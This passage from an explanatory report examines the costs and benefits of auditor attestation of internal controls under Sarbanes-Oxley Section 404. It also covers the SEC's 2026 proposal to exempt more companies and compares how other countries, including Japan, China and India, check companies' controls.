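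The Center for Audit Quality attributes the decline partly to simpler accounting rules and partly to COSO's 2013 framework. It also argues that companies' controls are catching errors sooner, since the average restatement came to cover little more than one year of accounts, and 46% of restatements in 2022 affected only unaudited quarterly figures. This is reasonable, but outside auditors, rather than the companies' own controls, may have found many of the quarterly errors during the annual audit.

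Companies also have some control over the number of restatements. Bloomberg Law's *Company Accounting Error Fixes Return to Pre-SPAC Boom Levels* notes that they often correct errors they consider immaterial through revisions in routine filings, without a formal restatement. Managers who want to avoid the attention that a Big R restatement draws have a reason to judge an error immaterial.

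## What does compliance cost?

A smaller company that needs a control audit pays its auditor roughly $70,000 to $220,000 a year more than for an audit of the accounts alone, and staff time and consultants can cost as much again. Large companies spend far more, but it is a much smaller share of their revenue. Researchers have also looked for indirect effects, such as companies abandoning research or deciding not to go public. Section 404 probably has some of these effects, but it is not the main reason that the number of US listed companies has halved since the 1990s.

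### What companies pay for

The direct costs are the extra amounts a company spends on staff time, consultants, software and the auditor's fee because of Section 404. At Calder Pumps, the invented company, the head office accountant would reconcile the subsidiaries' balances even without the law. The law adds the hours she spends documenting the reconciliation, the hours someone else spends testing it, and the auditor's work. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by Congress's audit agency, notes that companies have trouble separating these costs from others because the same staff and software also serve other purposes.

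The fee for the control audit is also hard to find, because companies disclose a single figure for audit fees. That figure covers the audits of controls and financial statements, reviews of quarterly accounts and some work on other regulatory filings. Even the auditor could not split it exactly, because many tests support the opinions on both controls and financial statements. Researchers therefore either ask companies to estimate the share that relates to controls, or compare total fees with and without the control audit requirement.

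### The first years

In its 2003 rules, the SEC predicted that complying with Section 404(a) would cost the average company about $91,000 a year, not including the auditor's fee.

Financial Executives International (FEI), whose members run company finance departments, surveyed 217 companies after the first year of compliance. They had spent an average of $4.36 million, according to SC Magazine's *No joy as SOX costs more than estimated*. Of that, $1.34 million was internal costs, $1.72 million was consultants, software and other outside costs, and $1.30 million was the auditor's extra fees. Excluding the auditor's fees, these companies spent more than 30 times the SEC's forecast.

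Comparing the SEC's forecast with FEI's survey is unfair to the SEC, because the forecast was an average for all public companies, most of them much smaller than FEI's respondents, which had average revenue of $5 billion. A later survey by the SEC's staff is a better test. Companies that had only a management report, with no control audit, spent an average of $425,000 and a median of $111,000 in their last fiscal year before the 2007 reforms. The forecast was not far off for a typical small company, but it was much too low as an average.

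Companies had underestimated the cost too. Compliance Week reported that 224 companies in an earlier FEI survey expected to spend an average of $3.14 million, over 60% more than previously anticipated. The further rise to $4.36 million may partly reflect the larger companies in the later survey, which had twice the average revenue.

### How far costs fell after 2007

In December 2008 and January 2009, SEC staff asked finance executives what they had spent before and after the new audit standard and the guidance for managers. SEC (2009) reports these figures for companies with control audits:

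| | Last year before the reforms | First year after | Expected for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | $2.87 million | $2.33 million | $2.03 million |
| Median total cost | $1.19 million | $1.04 million | $905,000 |
| Median audit fee for controls | $358,000 | $311,000 | $275,000 |

Companies with the highest costs might have been the most eager to answer the survey. To check for this, the staff telephoned 500 randomly chosen companies to encourage them to take part. Among mid-sized companies, those on the call list reported an average cost of $1,035,800 and the others $1,036,200, so this bias was probably small.

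The fall probably came partly from the reforms, not just from companies' growing experience. Companies in their second year of control audits after the reforms spent less than companies in their second year before them. This comparison holds experience constant, although it involves different companies. Companies in their first year of control audits saved little, if anything.

Internal labor was the largest expense in the SEC's survey and could exceed half the total. The GAO, citing a 2013 study based on survey data, instead lists auditor fees as the largest, at almost half. The ranking depends partly on how an hour of company staff time is valued, because the SEC's survey collected hours and SEC staff converted them into dollars.

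*Economic effects of SOX Section 404 compliance* (Alexander, Bauguess and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 2,901 responses from the survey. Most executives saw some benefits, but on average they did not think the benefits outweighed the costs, especially at smaller companies. Their view of the trade-off improved with experience. The SEC's 2026 proposal cites the study as showing that executives found the benefits of control audits greater than the costs, a stronger claim than the one in the study's summary.

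### Recent estimates

| Source | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GAO (2025) | Change in total audit fees at 98 companies that lost their exemption in 2020–2022 | Median rise of $219,000, or 13% |
| SEC (2020) | Estimate for companies with revenue below $100 million | $210,000 a year: $110,000 in audit fees and $100,000 in other costs |
| SEC (2020) | Estimate for companies with higher revenue but a public float below $250 million | $415,000 a year |
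| Protiviti (2023) | Survey of more than 500 people, covering internal costs only | About $700,000 at companies with one location, $1.6 million at those with ten or more |

The two SEC estimates come from the Federal Register's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020). The GAO also cites a survey by Protiviti, a consulting firm. The survey's figures are higher mainly because they include the cost of management's own assessment, which companies must pay for even when they are exempt from the audit.

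The GAO's $219,000 figure may overstate the cost of the control audit, because companies lose their exemption mostly by growing, and auditors charge larger companies more anyway. It may also miss some of the cost, because some companies pay their auditor to start testing controls a year early. The median fee had already risen by $80,000 in the year before companies lost the exemption. After adjusting for revenue, the GAO found that fees were 19% higher without the exemption. It warns that its sample does not represent all public companies.

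Other researchers found smaller effects. The SEC cites a 2017 study by Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon, who put the increase in audit fees at 8.8%, or about $100,000 a year. In the same year, Ge, Koester and McVay estimated $73,165 for companies with a market value below $300 million.

The paperwork section of the SEC's 2026 proposal contains a second, much higher estimate. There the SEC assumes that an exempted company would save 375 hours of staff time and $202,500 in professional fees. At the $616 an hour used elsewhere in the proposal, the total is $433,500, about twice the $210,000 the SEC also quotes. Both totals come from the SEC's 2020 estimate of 375 hours and $135,000 in fees, which adds up to $210,000 at $200 an hour. The SEC has since tripled the hourly rate and raised the fees by half to allow for inflation, without new evidence on how much work a control audit takes. Across the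 1,596 companies that the proposal would exempt, the two estimates differ by about $360 million a year.

But those companies are larger on average than the ones in most of the studies, and the SEC expects their costs to be higher. The true saving could therefore exceed $210,000 per company even if the SEC's method of updating the estimate is poor.

People also disagree about whether costs are rising. Protiviti told the GAO that internal costs stayed roughly flat from 2016 to 2023, partly because companies moved work to cheaper countries. The GAO found no significant change in audit fees from 2019 to 2023 in its own sample. But auditors and finance executives said costs had risen, and blamed PCAOB inspections. One audit committee member reported that hours spent testing controls had grown from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and audit fees from about $900,000 to $3 million. PCAOB officials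 replied that the standard had not changed since 2007. Both accounts could be true, because auditors may do more work under the same standard when inspectors criticize them, as DeFond and Lennox found.

### The burden on small and large companies

Much of the work does not grow in proportion to a company's size. Calder's accountant needs about as long to document a reconciliation of $3 million as one of $300 million. The early surveys show how this affects companies of different sizes:

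| Companies | Revenue | Cost of Section 404 | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Float of $75–100 million (SEC survey, medians) | $60–80 million | $395,000–$415,000 | 0.5–0.7% |
| Float of $100–700 million (SEC survey, medians) | $219–248 million | $693,000–$856,000 | About 0.3% |
| Large companies (FEI's first-year survey, averages) | $5 billion | $4.36 million | 0.09% |

The shares are rough because not every company answered the question about costs. The large companies' figure comes from the expensive first year, so the gap within any one year was probably wider than the table shows.

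Current estimates also suggest that compliance takes a larger share of revenue at smaller companies. A company with revenue of $100 million that pays $210,000 for its control audit spends 0.21% of its revenue on it, or about 4% of its profit if its profit margin is 5%. A company with revenue of $10 billion would have to spend $21 million to reach the same share of revenue. In Protiviti's survey, companies with revenue above $10 billion spent an average of about $1.8 million on internal compliance, so the control audit would have to cost more than $19 million to bring the total to $21 million.

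### Did investors and managers act as if it was costly?

Iliev (2010) compared companies with a public float just above the $75 million threshold with similar companies just below it. The companies above the threshold had significantly higher audit costs and lower share returns. Companies so close in size should otherwise differ little, so these gaps are probably due to the rule. In those years, the smaller companies did not yet have to publish a management report either, so the results measure the cost of both halves of Section 404, at a time when Auditing Standard No. 2 made control audits unusually expensive.

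Zhang (2007) studied the SEC's postponement of the requirement. Some companies got a longer delay than others only because their fiscal years ended on different dates. Among the smallest companies, those with the longer delay gained 1.3% in market value relative to the rest. At the group's median market value of $22 million, that is about $290,000, a plausible saving from a delay. Zhang found no significant difference among larger companies.

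Managers can also avoid the rule by keeping their company's float below the threshold, for example by borrowing instead of selling shares. If many do this, an unusual number of companies will have floats just under $75 million, a pattern economists call *bunching*. Dharmapala, in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, collected about 161,000 public float figures from annual reports. According to the SEC, he found bunching from 2003 to 2009 but almost none from 2010 to 2015. This fits the other evidence that control audits became cheaper after 2007.

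Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, estimated regulatory costs from the bunching of companies just below regulatory thresholds. As they explain in a 2021 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, also titled *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, companies would have no reason to stay below a threshold if the rules above it cost nothing. A company that stays below by borrowing more than it would like accepts a less suitable mix of debt and shares, which it will do only if complying would cost more. The number of companies just below the threshold therefore indicates how costly managers think the rules are. According to Columbia Business School, the estimates range from 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near certain thresholds and reach 4.3% for the median public company.

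The 4.3% covers many disclosure and governance rules introduced from 1992 to 2012, so critics of Section 404 can't attribute all of it to that section. For a company worth $500 million, 4.3% is $21.5 million, or about 100 years of control audits at $210,000 a year. Bunching also measures what managers want to avoid, which may include scrutiny that would benefit their shareholders.

### Fewer patents and more departures

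Gao and Zhang (2019) found that companies subject to Section 404 later produced significantly fewer patents than companies that were not, and that citations of their patents also fell. The drop in citations suggests that the companies did not give up only their least useful patents. Compliance may have taken money from research, and biotechnology companies have told the SEC that they would spend the savings from an exemption on scientists and clinical trials. But patents are an incomplete measure of innovation because many companies protect their ideas by keeping them secret.

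Some companies left the public markets. A company *goes private* when a buyer acquires all the shares that outsiders hold, and *goes dark* when it stops reporting to the SEC while outsiders still own shares. Engel, Hayes and Wang (2007) found that companies went private more often after the 2002 Act. Leuz and Triantis (2008) found a sharp rise in companies going dark, which they attributed largely to the Act. However, many of these companies were in distress or had poor prospects, and their share prices fell heavily when they went dark. Apparently, investors either did not think the savings made up for losing the reports or took the decision as a sign of worse problems.

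### Did Section 404 shrink the stock market?

The United States had over 8,000 public companies in the 1990s and has about 4,000 today. The number peaked in 1996, six years before Congress passed the Act and eight years before the first control audits, so Section 404 did not start the decline, though it could have made it worse.

Ewens and colleagues tested this with their cost estimates and found that regulation explains only a small part of the decline, and that it affects decisions to go public more than decisions to stop being public. They suggest that this is because a company pays some of the costs up front and cannot recover them, so only a company that is still private can avoid them. If they are right, studies of companies going dark look at the less important effect. Bova and colleagues (2014) found that after the Act more private companies chose to sell themselves to a public company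 instead of selling shares to the public.

The main rival explanations, which the SEC reviews in its 2026 proposal, are:

- **Mergers.** Public companies have bought many other companies, both public and private. Eckbo and Lithell (2025) found no shortage of listed companies once they counted each company together with those it had acquired.
- **Economies of scale.** Gao, Ritter and Zhu (2013) argue that small companies have become less profitable on their own, which gives them a reason to join a larger one.
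- **Private capital.** Ewens and Farre-Mensa (2020) point to the growth of private funding, which lets companies expand without selling shares to the public.

These explanations fit the timing better than Section 404 does. However, Lattanzio, Megginson and Sanati (2023) conclude that mergers and the regulatory changes of the early 2000s both played major roles. Those changes included much more than control audits, so this result does not show that Section 404 was a major cause.

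Since 2012, most newly public companies have been exempt from control audits for up to five years, but the GAO could not tell whether more companies had gone public as a result. If the audits had been the main obstacle to going public, the exemption should have produced a clear recovery in the number of companies doing so. Even a clear increase would not have shown how much the exemption contributed, because Congress relaxed several other rules at the same time.

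## Does an auditor's attestation add anything to management's own assessment?

An attestation probably adds something, but researchers disagree about how much, and the answer may depend on the kind of company. In the early years of Section 404, auditors' tests led companies to disclose weaknesses that managers had not reported. But after the SEC exempted some low-revenue companies in 2020, researchers found no decline in those companies' controls or accounts. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt about 60% of the companies that still need an attestation, many of them much larger than the ones it exempted in 2020.

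### Four exemptions

From 2003 to 2009, the SEC repeatedly postponed Section 404 compliance for companies with a public float below $75 million (SEC, 2026). These companies eventually had to publish management's report, but the auditor's attestation was still postponed in 2010, when Congress permanently exempted them from it in the Dodd-Frank Act. Congress also exempted emerging growth companies in the JOBS Act of 2012, and in 2020 the SEC exempted companies with annual revenue below $100 million and a float below $700 million.

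Each exemption gives researchers a group of companies without an attestation to compare with companies that have one:

| Exemption | Possible comparison | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| SEC delays, 2003–2009 | Companies just below the $75 million threshold and companies just above it | At first the smaller companies had no management report either, so the comparison does not isolate the auditor's contribution. |
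| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Small companies with only management's report and larger ones with both reports | The two groups differ in size, and managers can keep their company's float below the threshold. |
| JOBS Act, 2012 | Companies that went public before and after the Act, or one company before and after it loses the exemption | Congress relaxed other rules at the same time, and companies often lose the exemption because they have grown. |
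| SEC rule, 2020 | The same companies with an attestation and then without one | The companies have little revenue, so their accounts are often simple. |

Two studies of the JOBS Act, both cited by the SEC, illustrate how hard it is to isolate the effect of an attestation. Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon (2017) found that companies eligible for the Act's relief sold their first shares at a larger discount than companies that had gone public earlier. Investors may have wanted compensation for the missing attestation, but these companies also disclosed less about other matters. Lewis and White (2023) found fewer restatements among exempt biotechnology companies than among companies that went public before the Act and needed an attestation. They attributed this to the simple accounting of biotechnology companies, which often have no products to sell.

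### Do audited companies have better controls?

The SEC also compared what managers reported for fiscal years 2021 to 2024. It calls most companies with a float of at least $700 million *large accelerated filers* and most of those between $75 million and $700 million *accelerated filers*, because they must file their reports sooner. All other companies are exempt from attestation. The table gives the share of companies whose managers called ICFR ineffective:

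| Companies | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated filers | 3.9% | 5.6% | 6.5% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Accelerated filers | 12.1% | 18.2% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 15.7% |
| All others | 43.7% | 40.9% | 43.0% | 39.5% | 41.8% |

Managers don't need an auditor's opinion to admit to weaknesses, since those without one do so most often. But these figures don't show whether audits improve controls, because company size differs so much between the groups. A company with three people in its finance department has trouble separating duties with or without an audit. The middle group, accelerated filers, is also mixed, since the SEC's counts imply that about 125 of the 757 are already exempt, presumably as emerging growth companies.

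Weaknesses last longer at the exempt companies. About 25% of them reported ineffective controls in all four years, compared with 4.2% of accelerated filers and 0.4% of large accelerated filers. An adverse opinion from an auditor every year might have pushed some of the exempt companies to fix their controls, but others may have been unable to afford another accountant.

The gap in restatements is much smaller. For fiscal years 2021 to 2023, an average of 5.4% of exempt companies later made a Big R restatement, the more serious kind, compared with 4.8% of accelerated filers (both figures exclude emerging growth companies) and 1.6% of large accelerated filers. The similar rates for the first two groups could mean that attestation does little to prevent errors at companies of moderate size. But the exempt group includes more companies with little or no revenue, which restate less often, so the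 audits may reduce restatements even though the rates are similar.

### Why managers and auditors almost never disagree

Among companies with both reports, the SEC found only two cases in which managers and auditors published different conclusions. The published reports would agree almost as often if auditors had discovered most of the weaknesses themselves, so this agreement doesn't show that auditors merely repeat managers' conclusions.

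Suppose the managers of Calder Pumps, the invented company, plan to report effective controls. In January the auditor discovers that nobody has reconciled the subsidiaries' balances since September, and she tells the managers and the audit committee. The managers may argue that this is only a significant deficiency, not a material weakness. If they lose, they have little reason to still report effective controls, because her report would have to describe the weakness they left out. Both reports then call the controls ineffective. If the auditor gives in, both reports call them effective, so investors see two reports that agree in either case.

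Expecting an audit can also change what managers do earlier in the year. Calder's managers might restart the reconciliations in October, knowing the auditor will check them, and the weakness would then appear in neither report. The SEC acknowledges that its percentages for audited companies may therefore understate how many had a material weakness during the year, or would have had one without an audit. The SEC also used each company's last amended report, so a disagreement that the company later corrected might not appear in the data.

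### Evidence that attestation helps

To measure what an auditor's attestation adds, researchers need to know what managers would have reported without it. In a 2011 study that Congress requested in the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC's staff concluded that auditors' testing had generally led accelerated filers to disclose control deficiencies that managers had not previously disclosed. Attestation also appeared to make companies' reports on controls more informative and improve their financial reporting. The staff did not recommend exempting more companies from the requirement.

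This is good evidence that auditors once found weaknesses that managers had not reported, or made managers disclose them. It is less certain that auditors add as much today, because much of the research on attestation covers the first years of Section 404. Since then, auditors have gained experience, and the standards for an ordinary financial audit now require more attention to controls. The SEC expects that these changes may have reduced both the benefits and the costs of adding an attestation.

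Supporters also cite research that links weak controls to restatements, fraud, insider trading and less accurate analyst forecasts. Those studies compare companies with good and bad controls, not companies with and without an attestation. They support the requirement only if auditors lead companies to improve their controls, or alert investors to weaknesses that managers would have left out.

Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2009) studied companies that had reported control deficiencies and later received a clean opinion. Around the time of the opinion, the companies' cost of equity (the yearly return investors require for holding the shares) fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points. The SEC thinks this suggests a direct link between attestation and cheaper capital. But the fall is very large. For a company that pays out the same profit forever, a drop in the required return from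 10% to 8.49% makes the shares about 18% more valuable. Investors were probably also responding to the news that the companies had fixed their controls. A better test of the auditor's contribution would compare these companies with others whose managers announced similar repairs without an auditor's confirmation.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) used small companies' reports on their controls to study the benefits and costs of the exemption. They estimated extra audit fees of roughly $73,000 a year per company, or about $7.3 million for 100 such companies. Each discovery would cost nearly $1.5 million if the auditors of those 100 companies found five material weaknesses that managers would not have reported, and about $370,000 if they found twenty. Whether this is worth paying depends on the damage that hidden weaknesses do, such as inflated share prices or bad decisions based on wrong inventory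 figures. Hidden weaknesses are difficult to count at exempt companies, because no auditor has to test whether the controls work.

### What happened after the 2020 exemption?

The main evidence against the requirement comes from a 2024 working paper by McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues on the SEC's 2020 exemption. The share of newly exempt companies with an attestation fell significantly, but the researchers found no significant difference between these companies and those that still needed one in the material weaknesses managers reported or in the quality of the accounts.

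This comparison is more convincing than one between large and small companies, because the exempt companies had recently been under the same rule as the others. It suggests that removing the attestation did no great harm at low-revenue companies, at least at first. This may be because their auditors still had to examine the design of relevant controls and report any serious problems they found to the audit committee.

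The result on material weaknesses is harder to interpret than the result on accounts. Suppose 15 of 100 companies have a material weakness and all 15 report it. All 100 then lose their attestations and controls deteriorate. Now 20 have a weakness, but managers identify or admit only 15. The number of reported weaknesses hasn't changed, although controls and reporting are both worse. The finding that the accounts did not deteriorate makes this less likely, but researchers measure the quality of accounts indirectly and could miss a modest decline.

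Controls that a company built over years of audits won't disappear as soon as the audits stop. The SEC expects any effects of a new exemption to be gradual, and a 2024 paper could follow companies for only a few years. Applying the result to larger companies is also risky. A business with less than $100 million in revenue usually has fewer subsidiaries, currencies and types of contract than one worth $1.5 billion, so there are fewer places where an error could go unnoticed.

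### Why few exempt companies volunteer

Exempt companies can still pay for an attestation, but few do. Up to about 7% of them did so from 2005 to 2011, and fewer than 6% did in 2024. The SEC infers that most exempt companies think an attestation costs more than it is worth.

Managers' choices are some evidence against attestation at small companies, since managers know their own controls and finances better than regulators do. But a chief executive may not want outsiders to test the controls, even if shareholders would gladly pay for it. Some of the benefits also go to people outside the company. If attestations make investors more confident in small companies generally, even companies that didn't pay for one can raise money more easily. The SEC acknowledges both problems.

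It is surprising that more exempt companies with strong controls don't use an attestation to stand out. If enough of them did, investors might become suspicious of the rest, which would then have to get one too. Investors may once have had trouble telling which exempt companies had an attestation, and in 2013 the GAO urged the SEC to consider requiring companies to disclose this. Companies now check a box in the annual report to show whether they have one, but the share with a voluntary attestation has stayed low. Investors may reward an attestation at a small company too little to cover its largely fixed cost.

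Larger companies might be more willing to continue attestation voluntarily, because the fee matters less to them and they have already paid the start-up costs. The SEC expects some to do so. But many of the companies it exempted in 2020 had also paid those costs, and attestation among them still fell sharply.

### What the SEC proposed in 2026

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed to replace its overlapping categories of companies with two, and to require auditor attestations only from large accelerated filers. A company would enter that category only after its public float had been at least $2 billion for two years in a row and it had been subject to SEC reporting for at least 60 months. It would calculate its float from the average share price over the last ten trading days of its second fiscal quarter instead of the price on a single day.

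Suppose Calder's float, the value of the shares held by outsiders, is $1 billion. Calder needs a control audit today but would become exempt. If its float later rose to $2.3 billion one year and $2.5 billion the next, it would need an audit again for the second year. If the float then fell to $1.9 billion, Calder would still need an audit that year, because it would have to stay below $2 billion for two years to become exempt again.

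The proposal would exempt 1,596 companies that now need an attestation, of which 964 are large accelerated filers and 632 are accelerated filers. Only 1,146 companies, or 19% of those that report to the SEC on its domestic forms, would remain large accelerated filers, but they account for 93.5% of the market's total public float. Managers at exempt companies would still have to assess and report on internal controls, and auditors would still audit the accounts.

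The SEC has separately proposed to let companies publish accounts every six months instead of every quarter. If a company used both changes, its auditor would review its interim accounts once a year instead of three times, and would not audit its controls. The SEC acknowledges that investors in such companies would get less information and get it less often.

### The SEC's case

In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposals to Expand Emerging Growth Company Accommodations*, Atkins (2026) presented the plan as a way to encourage more companies, especially small and mid-sized ones, to go public and stay public. The SEC also argues that its $700 million threshold is out of date. In 2005 the threshold covered about 18% of companies and nearly 95% of total float, and it now covers 35% and 98.8%. A $2 billion threshold would roughly restore the original coverage.

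Restoring the 2005 coverage of the $700 million threshold is a reasonable ground for changing the definition of a large accelerated filer, but a weak one for exempting companies with floats between $75 million and $2 billion from attestation. The SEC created that threshold to decide which companies had to file their reports soonest. At the time, attestation was meant to apply to every company with a float of at least $75 million.

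The cost argument is also weaker for these companies than for smaller ones. The SEC emphasizes that attestation burdens small companies heavily relative to their size, but most small companies are already exempt. Even at the SEC's higher estimate of $433,500 a year, attestation would cost a company with a $1 billion float about 0.04% of that float.

A better argument is that analysts, journalists and institutional investors also watch larger companies. These companies report fewer material weaknesses too, so auditors may have less to find. But the SEC concedes that their controls may be good partly because auditors have been testing them.

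The SEC estimates that the whole package, which would also cut disclosure on subjects such as executive pay, would save companies about $1.87 billion a year. Attestation accounts for only part of that, about $335 million or $690 million a year, depending on which of the SEC's two estimates of the cost per company is used. The SEC puts the package's annual costs at $73,920, but this covers only some extra paperwork, so the estimates do not show that the benefits exceed the costs. The SEC discusses the possible loss of reliable information at length but puts no dollar value on it, saying that it lacks the data to estimate many of the effects.

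### Objections and interests

The proposed 60-month rule, which has drawn some of the most specific criticism, would exempt even the largest newly public companies for five years. Atkins (2026), in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Markets*, described it as building on the existing "on-ramp" for such companies, but a company now loses emerging growth status if it becomes large. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, notes that the exemption would cover newly listed technology companies worth more than $1 trillion.

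Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but opposes the proposal in its current form. His example is GE Vernova, an energy company that General Electric spun off. It has a float of $144 billion, about 75,000 employees and an auditor's opinion on its controls. It would probably become exempt because it has filed reports under its own name for less than 60 months. GE HealthCare, with a float of $34 billion, would be in the same position.

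The SEC would seem to gain little by exempting GE Vernova, which can easily afford the audit and is already public. Georgiev suggests that companies now classed as large accelerated filers keep that status during the transition, and that very large companies created by future separations have a much shorter wait for the attestation. The SEC itself asked whether the largest new companies should need one sooner, so it could accept this change and still keep the $2 billion threshold.

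Georgiev also rejects the SEC's emphasis on the 93.5% of total float that would remain covered. Securities law requires each company to inform its own investors. The 93.5% figure may reassure someone who owns shares in the whole market, but audits at other companies don't protect someone who owns shares in one exempt company.

Georgiev also objects on legal grounds. In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress exempted companies that are neither accelerated nor large accelerated filers but left the SEC to define those terms, so the SEC can expand the exemption by changing a definition. He questions whether Congress meant to allow so large a change. He cites the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance.

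Audit firms have a financial interest in keeping the requirement. Umesh, citing the Financial Times, reports that they could lose more than $400 million in fees, or roughly $250,000 for each company the SEC expects to exempt. That is a reason to examine their arguments carefully, but executives who would escape the scrutiny have an interest too. The large firms might recover some of the lost business. The SEC expects that, with more staff available, they could take clients from smaller audit firms, which would make the industry more concentrated.

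The deadline for comments was July 20, 2026, and the SEC had not adopted the proposal by the end of October. On October 30, opponents wrote to Atkins urging him to withdraw it and his related proposals. They argued that companies stay private mainly because Congress and regulators have made raising money privately so easy. Offerings under the most common private exemption raised nearly $2.4 trillion in 2025, compared with $588 billion in 2009. The opponents were wrong to claim that the SEC blames regulation alone for the decline in public companies, since its proposal discusses several other causes. But if easy access to private capital is the main cause, exempting companies from control audits will persuade few to go public.

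## How do other countries check internal control?

Most countries with large stock markets make listed companies report on their internal controls, but they differ on whether an outside auditor must check the report. Japan, China, South Korea and India require an auditor's opinion. Canada considered the same requirement and rejected it in 2006. The United Kingdom now asks boards to vouch for much more than their accounting controls, but does not require anyone outside the company to check their statements.

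| Country | Legal source | Start | Controls covered | Criteria | Must an auditor give an opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Basic Standard (2008) and audit guidelines (2010) | 2011–2012 | Managers: most business controls. Auditor: mainly financial reporting | The Basic Standard, modeled on COSO | Yes, on the controls |
| India | Companies Act 2013 | Years beginning April 2015 | Directors: most business controls. Auditor: financial reporting | Accounting institute's guidance | Yes, on the controls |
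| South Korea | External Audit Act | Review 2005, audit from 2019 | Financial reporting | National framework modeled on COSO | Yes, on the controls |
| Japan | Financial Instruments and Exchange Act | Years beginning April 2008 | Financial reporting | National standard modeled on COSO | Yes, on management's report |
| Canada | National Instrument 52-109 | 2008 | Financial reporting | A framework that managers choose | No |
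| United Kingdom | Corporate Governance Code, Provision 29 | Years beginning January 2026 | All material controls | None prescribed | No |
| European Union | Accounting Directive | About 2008 | Financial reporting (description only) | None prescribed | Only on the description |

### Japan's opinion on management's report

A Japanese auditor gives an opinion on management's report, not directly on the controls. The auditor concludes that the report fairly presents the results of management's assessment, in the specimen wording that biz-book.jp supplies for an auditing textbook. Suppose the managers of Calder Pumps, the invented company, report that their controls are ineffective because nobody has reconciled the subsidiaries' balances since September. An auditor who agrees gives a clean opinion in Japan but an adverse one in the United States. (Until 2007, US auditors gave opinions on both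 management's assessment and the controls.) Investors in Japan have to read management's report to find the weakness.

Japan also limits how much of a company managers must examine in detail. According to *J-SOX Explained* (2026), managers rank the group's business units, typically by sales, and select them from the largest down until they cover about two-thirds of the total. They then assess the important accounts in those units and the processes and software behind them.

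This saves work, but sales can be a poor guide to risk. Calder Sales makes $600 million of the group's $602 million of sales to outside customers. If managers ranked the units by those sales alone, they could assess only Calder Sales and leave out Calder Manufacturing, which makes all the pumps. The standard told managers to add other important processes, but not all of them did so carefully. Japan's Business Accounting Council, which writes the standard, noted in its draft revision (2022) that some material weaknesses had come to light in areas managers had not assessed. It also found that some companies had corrected earlier assessments without properly explaining why, and that Japan had not kept up with COSO's 2013 changes.

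The revised standard applies to fiscal years beginning on or after April 1, 2024, according to the Japan Audit & Supervisory Board Members Association (2023). Under it, managers should not apply the two-thirds figure mechanically. It also places more emphasis on fraud and on managers who override controls.

The Japan Foreign Trade Council (2023), a business group, doubted that a wider assessment would help. It cited official figures showing that only 20% to 30% of corrected reports involved weaknesses outside the assessed area. If that area covers about two-thirds of a company, weaknesses found late were at least as common inside it as outside. This is a reasonable argument against raising the two-thirds figure, but it is also evidence that the assessments worked poorly, because managers had examined those units and missed the problems. The assessments may still have helped, since the largest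 units are probably also the most complicated.

Another commenter partly blamed regulators for the system's weakness because they had left the standard unrevised for so long. Japan's Financial Services Agency (2023) replied that the remaining questions, including whether auditors should give an opinion directly on the controls, might require changes to the law and would take longer.

### Direct opinions in China, India and South Korea

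Five Chinese agencies issued the *Basic Rules for Enterprise Internal Control* (2008), also known as the Basic Standard, and planned for it to take effect in July 2009. The South China Morning Post's *New standard for firms to put mainland on international stage* reported that auditors of all companies listed on the mainland would then have to give opinions on controls. Experts told Compliance Week that the date was unrealistic because the state owned many of the companies and conflicts of interest were common. Dezan Shira's *What are the internal control frameworks in China?* (2014) gives the actual start as January 2011 for companies listed both in China and abroad, and January 2012 for those on the main boards in Shanghai and Shenzhen.

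China's standard covers operations and legal compliance as well as the accounts. The auditor's opinion covers only controls over financial reporting, but if she notices a material weakness elsewhere, she must describe it in her report. She doesn't have to search for such weaknesses, so a report that mentions none is only weak evidence that there are none. But a Chinese auditor who came across a problem like the one at Wells Fargo could report it publicly.

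India makes a similar division. Under the Companies Act 2013, directors of listed companies must state that their "internal financial controls" are adequate and work. The Act defines this term to include policies for the orderly and efficient conduct of business, according to KPMG's *First Notes* (2015). Such policies are hard to audit, and the current law limits the auditor's duty to controls "with reference to financial statements," according to the text published by India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI). Deloitte says the auditor's report on these controls became compulsory for years beginning on or after April 1, 2015.

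India's requirement is broader than Section 404 in that it also covers many companies with no listed shares. The government has exempted some private companies, according to *Internal Financial Controls* (2017), a presentation from the institute's western regional council. Indian auditors, unlike US auditors, can also give a qualified opinion, meaning that the controls are adequate except for a stated problem. *From Published Accounts* (Kishnadwala, 2025) collects qualified opinions for the 2024–25 fiscal year, including one on the electric scooter maker Ola Electric.

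In South Korea, auditors had reviewed listed companies' controls since 2005, mainly by checking each company's report on its own inspection. The revised External Audit Act replaced these reviews with direct audits, starting in 2019 with companies that had assets of at least 2 trillion won (about $1.5 billion). The audits were to cover these companies' subsidiaries from 2022, but the government delayed this by a year. Park reports in *Mandatory Implementation of Internal Accounting Control System Delayed by 1 Year* that companies had struggled to connect their subsidiaries' computer systems during the pandemic.

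Other countries have borrowed directly from the United States. Nigeria modeled its *FRC Guidance Assurance Engagement on ICFR* (2022) on the PCAOB's Auditing Standard No. 5.

### Canada and the European Union

Canada came close to copying Section 404. Its securities regulators proposed that larger listed companies publish both a management report on ICFR and an auditor's opinion. Supporters told the Canadian Securities Administrators (2007), the regulators' joint body, that rules like the American ones would keep Canadian companies competitive and maintain investors' confidence. British Columbia's regulator did not join the proposal and published its own views instead.

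In March 2006, Canadian regulators dropped their plan to require an internal control audit. Their notice, *Status of Proposed Multilateral Instrument 52-111* (2006), refers to the delays and debate in the United States over Section 404. Canada was therefore rejecting the costly early version of the audit, so its decision is weaker evidence against the version US auditors have used since 2007.

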